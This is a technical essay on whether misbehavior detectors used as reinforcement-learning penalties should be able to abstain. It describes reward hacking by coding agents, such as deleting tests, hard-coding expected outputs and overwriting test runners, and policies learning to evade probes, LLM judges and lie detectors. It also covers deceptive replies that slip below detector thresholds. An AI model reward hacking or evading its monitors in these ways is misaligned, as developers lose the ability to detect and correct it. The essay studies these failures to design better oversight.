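# Should learned misbehavior detectors abstain when used as training penalties?

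## How a misbehavior detector becomes a training penalty

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models on tasks that a program can score. The model attempts a task many times, the program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. If the scoring has a loophole, training can also teach the model to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is a learned misbehavior detector, a classifier that scores each attempt for signs of cheating and lowers the reward accordingly. Such detectors normally return a verdict on every attempt, and whether they should be able to abstain instead is an open design question.

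A coding agent with a failing test can get a passing grade by repairing the code or by removing the test that exposes the bug, as *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The repair deserves the full reward and the removal deserves less. But suppose the agent has rewritten half the test file in a way that resembles nothing in the detector's training data, and the tests now pass. The change could be a legitimate correction of a bad test or a way to hide the bug. The detector will still produce a score, and that score will go into the reward, even though it is unclear what the reward should be.

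No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a misbehavior detector that could truly abstain. The evidence has to come from related work, such as studies of detectors that must always give an answer, training methods that discard flagged attempts, and classifiers that can abstain but whose outputs aren't used to train a model.

### Reward from sampled rollouts

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns probabilities to outputs. A rollout is one complete output or sequence of actions sampled from the policy. Jiang and colleagues use Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, as the policy. In each rollout, the model has up to three rounds of writing files and seeing test results. The reward R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise.

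Much of the recent work on detectors as penalties uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each task GRPO samples a group of rollouts, collects their rewards, and gives rollout i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. (There are variants. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions one, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and another, DAPO, that loosens the clipping.)

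Only differences in reward within a group affect the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes that a group whose rollouts nearly all earn the same reward therefore contributes almost nothing, however many of them were wrong. Likewise, if all eight rollouts for a problem cheat and the detector gives them the same high score, subtracting the group average cancels the penalty, and the correct detections have no effect on the policy.

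GRPO also holds the policy near its starting point by subtracting β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves toward outputs that the reference model would rarely produce.

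Designers usually build and test detectors before training starts, so a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point also keeps it nearer to the outputs on which they tested the detector. This protection can be weak. If training makes an output that the starting model gives once in a hundred attempts nearly certain, the KL divergence is about log 100, or 4.6. With β at 0.001, a value used in practice, the resulting penalty is less than 0.005, while advantages are typically around 1.

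### Subtracting the detector's score

Let ψ, between 0 and 1, be the detector's score for a rollout, with high values for suspected misbehavior. Let λ be the penalty weight. Jiang and colleagues train on the reward

r = R − λψ

The common alternative uses a threshold t, so the reward is R − λ if ψ is at least t and R otherwise. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares both forms. In its coding environment, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, can overwrite the function that runs the tests. Passing earns 3.0, code that compiles earns another 0.5, and the standard penalty is 3.0. Jiang and colleagues also tried an intermediate penalty, λ·max(0, ψ − 0.5), which is zero for scores below 0.5.

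A small example shows how a missed detection affects training. Suppose a group has eight rollouts, passing gives a reward of 1, and a flag subtracts 2. Two rollouts fix the bug, two tamper with the test, and four fail honestly. Without a detector, all four passing rollouts get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces tampering as much as repair. If a detector flags one tampering rollout and misses the other, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, −1 and four zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The flagged rollout then gets an advantage of −1.89, the honest failures get −0.38, and the two repairs and the missed tampering all get +1.13. Over many such groups, training favors whatever kind of tampering the detector misses. Evasion is a change in the policy that lowers the detector's score while the misbehavior continues, and experiments have produced it repeatedly.

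The size of λ matters separately from the quality of the detector. Jiang and colleagues ran one set of experiments with λ at 0.5, on problems that included some with deliberately wrong visible tests. Their probe gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88 and failing rollouts 0.16, so the average reward after the penalty was 0.56 for a cheating pass and −0.08 for a failure. The probe detected the cheating, but cheating still earned more reward than failing. On held-out problems, 81% of passing solutions cheated, about the same as with no penalty. With λ at 10, the share was 2.7%.

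*MiRL* (2026), a method for correcting agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a binary reward instead of a penalty weight. A rollout receives 1 if the tests pass and a language-model judge finds that the policy avoided the misbehavior, and 0 otherwise, so a detected cheat receives the same reward as an honest failure. This rule is simple, but it does not let the judge abstain, since a rollout that the judge could not assess would still have to count as either avoiding the misbehavior or not.

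### Probes and judges

The two common kinds of detector take different inputs. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it generates text. Wong and colleagues use a small network that processes the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and combines the results into one score. For the coding environment, they trained it on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. One of Jiang and colleagues' probes scores every token using activations from two of the model's 36 layers, then averages the eight highest scores. It adds about 3 milliseconds per rollout. Probes take little extra compute because the policy has to compute its activations anyway. Their drawback is that training changes the network whose activations they read.

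A language-model judge is a second model that receives the task, the output and a written description of the misbehavior, and returns a rating. The main judge used by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3 235B, returns a whole number from 0 to 10, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. Such a coarse scale limits the choice of threshold. With another judge, no usable threshold brought the false-alarm rate down to the researchers' target.

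Neither probes nor language-model classifiers are plainly better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studied how to detect cyber misuse in what users send to a model, found that probes complement language-model classifiers well, but that both remain hard to make robust to changes in the data.

### What the error rates measure

The coding probe of Wong and colleagues, at its standard threshold, caught 51% of cheating outputs and wrongly flagged 9.6% of honest ones. Applied to 1,000 rollouts of which 100 cheat, those rates give roughly these counts:

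| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Honest | 86 | 814 | 900 |
| Total | 137 | 863 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of cheating rollouts that the detector flags, here 51 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of honest rollouts that it flags, here 86 out of 900. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. At a strict setting, the same probe flagged 0.8% of honest outputs but only 13% of the cheating, while at a loose setting it flagged 88% of the cheating but also 39.7% of honest outputs.

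At these rates, overwriting the tests earns about 1.97 on average, because it earns 3.5 before any penalty and has a 51% chance of losing 3.0. An honest attempt that compiles and succeeds 35% of the time, which is roughly the solve rate when cheating took off in those runs, earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.29, or 1.26. Cheating therefore earns more on average even before the policy has adapted to the probe. Wong and colleagues do the same calculation for a simulated detector that is right 90% of the time and get 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

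The AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cheating rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC depends heavily on what the designer labels as misbehavior. On problems with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on successful cheating. These detectors had an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65 when tested on all attempts at cheating, including failed ones. Detectors trained with labels that covered attempts had an AUC of at least 0.94.

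Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the rollouts that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.2, about a fifth misbehave. A detector can rank rollouts well and still be poorly calibrated, which matters because the reward R − λψ uses the score itself. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, one probe gave honest passing solutions an average score of about 0.2 late in training. With λ set to 10, the penalty on these solutions averaged about 2 points, twice the reward for passing. The probe still ranked well, with an AUC above 0.9 as training continued. Yet the share of attempts that contained no solution at all rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, as one would expect if the penalty on honest code exceeded its reward.

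All of these measures depend on both the detector and the distribution of outputs it is tested on. In the table, 37% of flagged rollouts cheated. If half of all rollouts cheated, that share would rise to 84% even with the same error rates. The error rates also change with the outputs. Wong and colleagues set thresholds for false-positive rates of 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data, but the actual rates on outputs from the coding environment were 9.6% and 39.7%, even before any policy had trained against the probe.

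Training then changes the outputs further and selectively. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of reward models learned from human preferences, concludes that fitting existing labels well is not enough; the reward model must also remain reliable in the regions that optimization will push the policy toward. *DeepSeekMath* raises the same concern about its own reward model and experiments with retraining it on fresh outputs from the policy, mixed with 10% older data.

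### A third answer

A detector with a reject option can return good, bad, or no verdict. Reject options are well established in machine learning. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) defines a predictor that returns either a label or "reject", with a fixed loss for rejecting that determines when it should reject. *DRMD* (2025) gives a malware classifier a reject action for missing information, high uncertainty or drift in the data, and retrains the classifier on the samples it rejected. But *DRMD* trains the classifier itself, not a separate policy that earns rewards from the classifier's verdicts.

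An unjudged output is a rollout on which the detector abstains. Coverage is the share of rollouts the detector judges, and selective risk is its error rate on those rollouts.

Detector abstention is easy to confuse with the subject of a separate literature, language models that decline to answer users. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a model should answer when it is right more than half the time. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse unanswerable questions, and finds that it refuses far too many answerable ones unless those refusals are penalized. In both papers the policy abstains from answering, whereas a detector abstains from judging the policy's output, which may not contain a refusal at all.

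*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model answers factual questions and may say "I don't know" for half the reward. The judge that grades the answers cannot abstain, because a threshold converts its probability that an answer is correct into accept or reject. At the strictest setting the threshold was above 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a probability of 0.96. It rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on. The experiment is only loosely analogous to misbehavior detection, since the task is trivia and the errors are all false alarms. Still, it shows that a few forced verdicts can change a model's behavior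 across a whole category of questions. A judge able to abstain might have withheld a verdict on those eleven answers. Whether that would have prevented the refusals depends on what reward the answers received instead.

The first of two decisions is when the detector should abstain. If it abstains too rarely, bad verdicts still affect the reward, and if it abstains too often, it supervises very little. The second is what training does with an unjudged output. It can subtract an abstention penalty κ, so that the reward is R − κ, drop the rollout from the update, or escalate the rollout to a slower and more reliable judge, human or machine. If κ is zero, the agent that rewrote half the test file gets the same reward as it would for a genuine repair, even if the rewrite hides a cheat. If κ equals λ, an honest but unusual correction gets the same penalty as a detected cheat.

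## How accurate detectors fail once a policy is trained against them

Abstention can only help with mistakes that a detector has some chance of detecting, so a designer needs to know why detectors fail during training. They fail for three reasons, which can all occur in a single training run.

One cause of failure is selection, in which training favors whatever kind of cheating the detector already misses, as in the earlier example of test tampering. The detector would do as well as before on its old test set, but the policy now mostly produces the cases the detector gets wrong.

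Training can also lead the policy to produce outputs that are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the detector's training data. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on rollouts in which nearly all the cheating was tampering with tests. The probe's AUC was 0.67 on rollouts where the policy hard-coded the expected answers instead, and it rose to 0.997 once they added training examples of that kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs.

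The last cause affects only probes that read the policy's own activations, not judges that read just the text. Training changes the network, so the same text can later produce different activations and a lower probe score.

Abstention works best on unfamiliar outputs, provided the detector can identify them as unfamiliar. When training selects for outputs the detector misses, abstention helps only if those outputs get middling scores. A cheat that the detector confidently scores as honest will pass any abstention rule based on that score. Abstention helps least when training shifts the model's representations, because an uncertainty estimate computed from the same activations can shift with them. Detecting the shift would require another signal, such as the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

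### Random and systematic errors

Training against a detector can select for its errors only if they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly good or bad, and systematic if it depends on something else about the task or output, such as its format or a keyword.

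Suppose a detector's errors are random. It flags a share TPR of cheating rollouts and a share FPR of honest ones, and each flag costs λ. On average, cheating loses λ·TPR and honest work loses λ·FPR. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference affects the policy:

extra penalty for cheating = λ(TPR − FPR) = λJ

Gupta and Joshi give the same factor J for verifiers that reward correct answers. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds a further factor.) A detector that is right 90% of the time on both cheating and honest rollouts has a J of 0.8, so on average it has the same effect as a perfect detector with a penalty weight one fifth smaller. The designer can compensate by raising λ. The policy can't exploit the errors, because every way of cheating is equally likely to escape detection.

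Now suppose the detector still catches 90% of cheating overall, but only 10% of one particular kind, which starts out as a tenth of all cheating. With a false-positive rate of 10%, J is still 0.8 on the policy's original outputs. If the policy moves all its cheating to this kind, J falls to zero, and the penalty falls equally often on cheating and honest work. The two detectors have the same overall error rates on the original outputs, so testing those rates there would not have told them apart.

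Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by planting them in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers. The verifier rewards correct answers, so wrongly accepting a bad one corresponds to a missed detection. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. Then they made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean verifier, stalled at 64.3% with one such word, and fell to 0.6% with another. The second word belonged to a style of answering that got the sums wrong, so training reinforced that style. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the policy did not adopt it.

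The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A verifier that seldom made the planted error at the start could still cause a complete collapse. In one comparison, errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while errors on both sides, which were strictly more common, caused only a plateau. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy already produced it.

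Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm in these experiments. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and kept learning. This suggests that a misbehavior detector's false alarms on one style of honest output are tolerable if the policy can easily switch to another. False alarms are much worse when the detector penalizes every honest output.

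Random errors can be harmful. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions left Qwen2.5-7B at 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts at worst slow learning. Systematic errors aren't always disastrous. In another study in the survey, unit tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the training reward without affecting held-out accuracy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) objects that the reassuring studies model verifier error as random corruption, while a real test suite's errors persist on the same tasks. That objection is stronger for a learned detector, because its errors come from regularities it picked up in training.

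### Probes and judges in three environments

Besides the coding environment described earlier, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in two others, each with its own loophole. In the medical environment, a patient's question comes with a suggested diagnosis that is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns half the reward of a correct answer. In the biography-writing environment, the reward gives detail twice the weight of accuracy, so the model can increase its reward by inventing facts. They ran each setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

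In the coding environment, most runs still ended in reward hacking, whether the penalty came from a probe or a judge. A run counts as hacking if cheating solutions outnumber correct ones or if correct solutions largely disappear. Policies trained against the judge ended up slightly better at coding than the starting model but far worse than a policy trained without the loophole. Policies trained against the probe ended up slightly worse than the starting model.

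Evasion explains only part of this. On benchmark data, the judge caught 67% of the cheating and flagged 3.5% of honest outputs. At those rates, the same calculation that put cheating ahead under the probe gives an average of about 1.48 for cheating and about 1.45 for an honest attempt. So the two were roughly level before the policy had adapted to the judge. Evasion then made matters worse, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43% over the first three judge-penalty runs.

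To separate accuracy from exploitability, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time by randomly flipping true labels. The 90% and 70% versions suppressed cheating and preserved performance at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The 90% result is what one would predict from expected rewards. The 70% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because cheating against that detector still earns about 1.4, while an honest attempt earns about 0.65. That the 70% detector matched the real ones mostly shows how badly the real ones did.

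Benchmark accuracy also did not distinguish good judges from bad ones. GLM 5.1, a larger model, had almost the same accuracy and recall as Qwen3 235B on the coding benchmark, but policies trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained against Qwen3 235B. The stronger judges lost less accuracy as training went on. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

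For probes, the researchers could measure selection and representation drift separately by also running each rollout's text through the original model and scoring those activations. A low score there means that the text's content is enough to escape the probe. Representation drift is the probe's score on the trained policy's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first found text that escaped the probe, and drift followed only after cheating had become the dominant behavior. The probe's scores run from 0 to 1, and drift averaged −0.24, concentrated around the layer that the probe read. A probe reading a frozen copy of the model, which cannot drift, would probably have failed in these runs too.

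Representations can drift even when the policy never cheats. In one such run, with a loose threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them false alarms. Over 400 steps, the flags fell almost to zero as the representations drifted. The run looked successful judging by its outputs, but afterwards the probe caught only 48% of a fixed set of cheating outputs, down from 89%.

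This is the best argument in the study for letting a probe abstain, though it comes from a single run. If the probe had abstained on honest rollouts it couldn't classify, and abstentions carried a smaller penalty than flags, the policy would have been penalized less and might have drifted less.

### How large the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues measured the strength of a detector's signal as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. They varied it by setting λ to half, one or two times the reward for a correct solution, by moving the threshold, and by changing the form of the penalty. Stronger signals were associated with less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. For probes, they were also associated with more drift, but the correlation was only −0.24, so the evidence linking stronger signals to less hacking is much firmer than the evidence linking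 them to more drift.

With weak penalties, the policy showed little sign of evasion. It learned to cheat, and the occasional penalty wasn't enough to stop it. With the strongest penalties, which were proportional to the probe's score and had a penalty weight λ of twice the reward, 40% of runs degenerated and the policy stopped producing real attempts. At that weight almost every rollout loses reward, so a useless answer with a very low score can earn more than an honest but incorrect attempt with a moderate one, and training reinforces the useless answer. Dropping flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them produced no drift, though cheating still got through.

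The next table shows how λ affected policies in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Some of the problems used to train these policies had deliberately wrong tests. The results are averages over the first 120 training steps, measured on held-out problems.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating, as % of passing solutions | Honest passes, as % of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
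| 1 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 27.4 |

The detector's average scores roughly explain where the change occurs. If ψ_c is the average score of a cheating pass and ψ_f is that of a failed attempt, cheating earns 1 − λψ_c and failing earns −λψ_f, so cheating earns more than failing until λ exceeds 1/(ψ_c − ψ_f). In the runs with λ = 1, the two scores were 0.89 and 0.05, which puts the crossover near 1.2. At λ = 0.5, well below the crossover, longer training made cheating worse, and 95% of passing solutions cheated between steps 140 and 240. At λ = 1, just below it, six runs that continued to step 360 stopped cheating. The averages alone don't explain that recovery, but an honest pass still earned far more than a cheating one whenever the policy could manage it.

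The penalty weight λ also has an upper limit. An honest pass with average score ψ_h earns 1 − λψ_h, which beats a failed output with a score of zero only if λ is below 1/ψ_h. For the probe that drove the policy to submit empty solutions, ψ_h was about 0.2, so the limit was about 5, but λ was 10. Late in training with the same probe, 17% of attempts were honest passes at λ = 2, compared with 6% at λ = 10. The main activation probe scored honest passes at around 0.005, so λ = 10 was far below its limit of about 200.

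The hinged penalty, which is zero for scores below 0.5, comes closest to abstention in these experiments. Applied to the same probe, it kept honest passes at 17% of attempts late in training. Cheating was 5.2% of passing solutions, compared with 0.6% under the ordinary penalty. The hinge is still not the same as abstention, because it treats a score of 0.45 the same as 0.01, whereas a detector that abstained could assign a separate reward to the 0.45. But the results show that ignoring doubtful scores can protect honest work and let some cheating back in.

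Wong and colleagues applied their lessons from the coding environment to the medical and biography environments. They lowered thresholds to catch more cheating, added easier problems and used a stronger judge. When using probes, they also dropped flagged rollouts. In the medical environment, these changes cut agreement with wrong diagnoses by 22 to 23 percentage points, back to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the original judge penalty had no effect, but the improved version cut the hacking rate by 86 points. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points. That probe caught 68% of hacking outputs in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training, as one would expect if selection or unfamiliar outputs had already weakened it.

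### A detector that failed and one that held up

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Jiang and colleagues let the policy edit its solution but not the tests. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. With penalties from their activation probes at λ = 2 or 10, the share was 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The probes also kept detecting cheating during training. In the runs that used the best-performing probe, its AUC on the policy's passing rollouts was 0.999 in the first 20 steps and 0.94 in steps 61 to 120, although the later figure is based on only 36 cheating rollouts.

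A text-based detector, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the final files, served in the same role. Before training, it had an AUC of 0.95 on held-out problems. At λ = 10, its AUC on the policy's passing rollouts fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. By then, 46% of passing training rollouts cheated, and the detector scored 339 of 344 cheating solutions below 0.5.

With an AUC that low, honest solutions usually got higher misbehavior scores than cheating ones, so the penalty fell mainly on honest work. An abstention band around 0.5 would have helped little, because the cheating solutions tended to score as more honest than the honest ones. There was a lot of variation around the average, though. Most of the late cheating came from a few runs, and the uncertainty interval for the AUC in steps 121 to 240 ran from 0.08 to 0.78.

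Another result from the same study suggests that text, like activations, can be a good basis for a penalty. A logistic regression on 22 simple features of the final files, including whether the expected outputs appear literally in the code, had an AUC of 0.98 and kept cheating at 1.2% of passes through step 240. The word-frequency detector had relied on features that often accompanied cheating, while these 22 were closer to what makes this kind of cheating work, so a policy could not easily change them and still pass. Using only seven of the features worked less well, with 10.5% cheating in the first 120 steps.

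This study's conditions favored detection. The prompt told the policy that a solution which recognized the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as a success, so most of the cheating was open to begin with. The detectors had also been trained on many thousands of labeled rollouts from the same model doing the same kind of task. A developer who doesn't yet know what the policy will exploit would have neither advantage.

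### A lie detector that acts on the labels

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) applies the detector earlier, before the policy is optimized. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. A probe on the original Llama-3.1-8B scores the replies. An expensive labeler who recognizes lies checks the replies the probe flags, and a cheap labeler who prefers lies to the truth handles the rest. The simulated labelers assign a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie.

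The researchers turn these rewards into preferences, so that an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time. A reward model learns from the preferences, and GRPO trains the policy on the reward model's scores. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy stresses that the detector is not part of the reward function and affects the policy only through the preference data. This differs from a penalty on each rollout. Because the detector never reads the policy's changing activations, representation shift can't explain any evasion, which has to come from the content of the replies.

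If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would earn 2(1 − TPR) − TPR, or 2 − 3·TPR, on average, where TPR is the detector's true-positive rate. This is less than the truth earns if the detector catches more than a third of lies. Under GRPO, however, over 85% of the policies' replies were deceptive when the TPR was below roughly 75%. For example, a policy trained against a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, while one trained against a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time. The gap between one third and three quarters roughly indicates how much a policy can gain by choosing among lies.

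The training method made a large difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of replies and never samples new ones from the policy. With DPO, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got weaker and stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to limited exploration. GRPO samples several replies to each question and trains the policy toward those that score well, while DPO uses a single pair, which gives the policy little opportunity to discover which features of a lie help it avoid detection.

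The KL penalty also mattered when the detector was mediocre. With a true-positive rate of about 70%, policies trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive replies about 90% of the time, and raising β brought deception down toward zero. With a true-positive rate of about 90%, changing β made much less difference. Replies also became repetitive and unnatural as β fell.

The deceptive policy trained with the 57% detector produced replies that nearly all scored below the detector's threshold, but many of them scored well above truthful replies. If the detector had abstained on this middle range, many of these replies could have gone to the costly labeler instead of passing. But the policy had learned to stay under one particular threshold, and if training had included a second, lower threshold, it might have learned to stay under that.

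False alarms caused trouble in this setting too. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave left out the costly labeler, so a truthful reply that the detector wrongly flagged received −1. Deception then rose again when the true-positive rate went above 90%, because reaching that rate required accepting many more false alarms. The researchers suspect that these wrong labels gave the reward model extra information about the detector. This result and the drift that Wong and colleagues saw in a run without cheating give some reason to think that penalizing honest outputs helps teach evasion, as well as wasting reward.

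### When evasion happens

Evasion is common in these experiments but not inevitable. The table compares some of the runs. The number of outputs sampled matters because each one is a chance to discover an error in the detector.

| Detector | Examples it learned from | Outputs sampled in a run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, standard probe | Deception in unrelated tasks | 102,400 | Most runs hack |
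| Wong and colleagues, specialized probe | Cheating in the same environment | 102,400 | Hacking suppressed, but drift of −0.32 in new runs |
| Jiang and colleagues, word frequencies | Cheating in the same environment | 1,920 | Cheating returns to 46% of passes |
| Jiang and colleagues, activation probes | Cheating in the same environment | 960 to 2,880 | 1–5% of passes cheat in the first 120 steps |
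| Cundy and Gleave, 57% true-positive rate | Lies from the same dataset | 150,000 | 93% of replies deceptive |
| Cundy and Gleave, 95% true-positive rate | Lies from the same dataset | 150,000 | 8% of replies deceptive |

The conditions that seem to separate the outcomes are these:

- The detector catches most of the misbehavior that the policy can actually reach, including kinds that are rare at the start. Examples from the same environment help a great deal.
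- Its remaining errors have no pattern that the policy can learn to produce. The word-frequency detector failed this condition within 1,920 rollouts.
- The penalty is large enough that detected cheating earns less than honest failure, and small enough that honest success still earns more than a useless answer.
- Honest work pays often enough to compete. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard coding problems with easier ones, 60% of runs without a detector ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard problems.
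- Training explores little, or a KL penalty holds the policy near an honest starting point.

The KL penalty seems to matter less when the detector is accurate. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, it decided the outcome when the detector was mediocre but hardly mattered when the detector was good. Jiang and colleagues used very accurate probes and found that cheating made up 2.8% of passes even with the KL coefficient β at 0.0001. A strong KL penalty may therefore partly substitute for a good detector, although it also limits what the policy can learn.

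It is unclear how far the successes would carry over to larger training runs. Jiang and colleagues trained policies against their activation probes with at most about 3% as many sampled outputs as Wong and colleagues used. Drift still affected the specialized probe in the table, which had good training data and was used with the larger number of outputs. All the policies had eight billion parameters or fewer. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to have clearer internal signs of deception, which would help detectors, but also to learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. When they gave the reward model better information about which lies had escaped detection, the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before the policy became honest.

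## Choosing when the detector should abstain

A detector should choose among its three answers based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) solved this problem for machines that read badly printed characters, and the solution applies to training penalties with little change.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a rollout misbehaves, given everything the detector can see. A wrongful penalty costs a, a missed misbehavior costs b and an abstention costs c. The expected cost of each answer is then:

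- a(1 − p) for "bad"
- bp for "good"
- c for abstaining

Abstaining is cheaper than answering "good" if p is above c/b, and cheaper than answering "bad" if p is below 1 − c/a. So the detector should abstain when

c/b < p < 1 − c/a

Some value of p meets both conditions only if c, the loss from abstaining, is less than ab/(a + b). If c is larger, the detector should always give a verdict, switching from "good" to "bad" at p = a/(a + b), where the two verdicts have the same expected loss.

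Suppose a missed cheat is four times as bad as a wrongful penalty, so that a = 1 and b = 4, and let c = 0.4. Abstention is worthwhile because c is below its limit of 0.8, and the detector should abstain when p is between 0.1 and 0.6. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 1.2 for "good", 0.7 for "bad" and 0.4 for abstaining. Without a reject option, the detector would flag rollouts when p is above 0.2, so four fifths of the abstention range covers probabilities at which it would otherwise have flagged the rollout. When missed cheating is the worse error, abstention mainly protects honest work from penalties and does less to stop additional cheating.

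Choosing the losses is harder than doing the algebra. The rule weighs each rollout separately, but Egashira and colleagues found that grading errors do the most damage when they follow a pattern the policy can learn. So b should be higher for a cheat the policy could easily repeat than for a one-off. The right c depends on what training does with unjudged outputs, and abstaining on a cheat may do more harm than abstaining on honest work.

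Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, allow for that difference. If abstaining costs c_h on an honest rollout and c_m on a misbehaving one, abstention can help only when

a·c_m + b·c_h < ab

This condition rules out giving an unjudged output a fraction k of the full penalty when the harm is proportional to the gap between the penalty a rollout gets and the one it deserves. In that case c_h = ka and c_m = (1 − k)b, so the left side equals ab whatever k is. A partial penalty is a blend of the two verdicts, and on average a blend can't do less harm than the better of them. Abstention can help only if it brings in something else, such as a more reliable judge, or if the harm grows faster than the penalty, as it seems to have done when heavy penalties on honest code led a policy to stop submitting solutions.

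The thresholds apply to the true probability p, which a raw score may not match. Suppose a certain score is three times as common among cheating rollouts as among honest ones. If 10% of rollouts cheat, p is 0.25 and the detector should abstain. It should answer "good" if 1% cheat (p = 0.03) and "bad" if half cheat (p = 0.75). The share of cheating rollouts changes during training, so a fixed range of scores for abstaining will gradually stop matching the costs used to choose it.

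The probabilities are only estimates, even when the share of cheating is stable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera et al., 2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. For a misbehavior detector, this suggests tuning the two ends of the band separately on labeled rollouts, starting from c/b and 1 − c/a.

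### Coverage and selective risk

Selective risk is the detector's error rate on the rollouts it judges, and coverage is the share of rollouts it judges. To weight the two kinds of error differently, selective risk can instead be defined as the average loss on the judged rollouts, with a loss of a for a wrongful penalty and b for a miss.

For an example, take 1,000 rollouts and a perfectly calibrated detector that gives only five different scores:

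| Score p | Rollouts | Cheating | Verdict if forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | Good |
| 0.15 | 160 | 24 | Good |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | Bad |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | Bad |
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | Bad |

With the same losses as before, the detector should abstain first where a forced verdict has the highest average loss. That loss is 0.70 at a score of 0.30, 0.60 at 0.15 and 0.20 at 0.80.

| Abstains at | Coverage | Missed cheats | Wrongful flags | Selective risk (error rate) | Total cost, with abstentions |
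|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 36 | 92 | 12.8% | 236 |
| 0.30 | 90% | 36 | 22 | 6.4% | 206 |
| 0.15, 0.30 | 74% | 12 | 22 | 4.6% | 174 |
| 0.15, 0.30, 0.80 | 64% | 12 | 2 | 2.2% | 194 |

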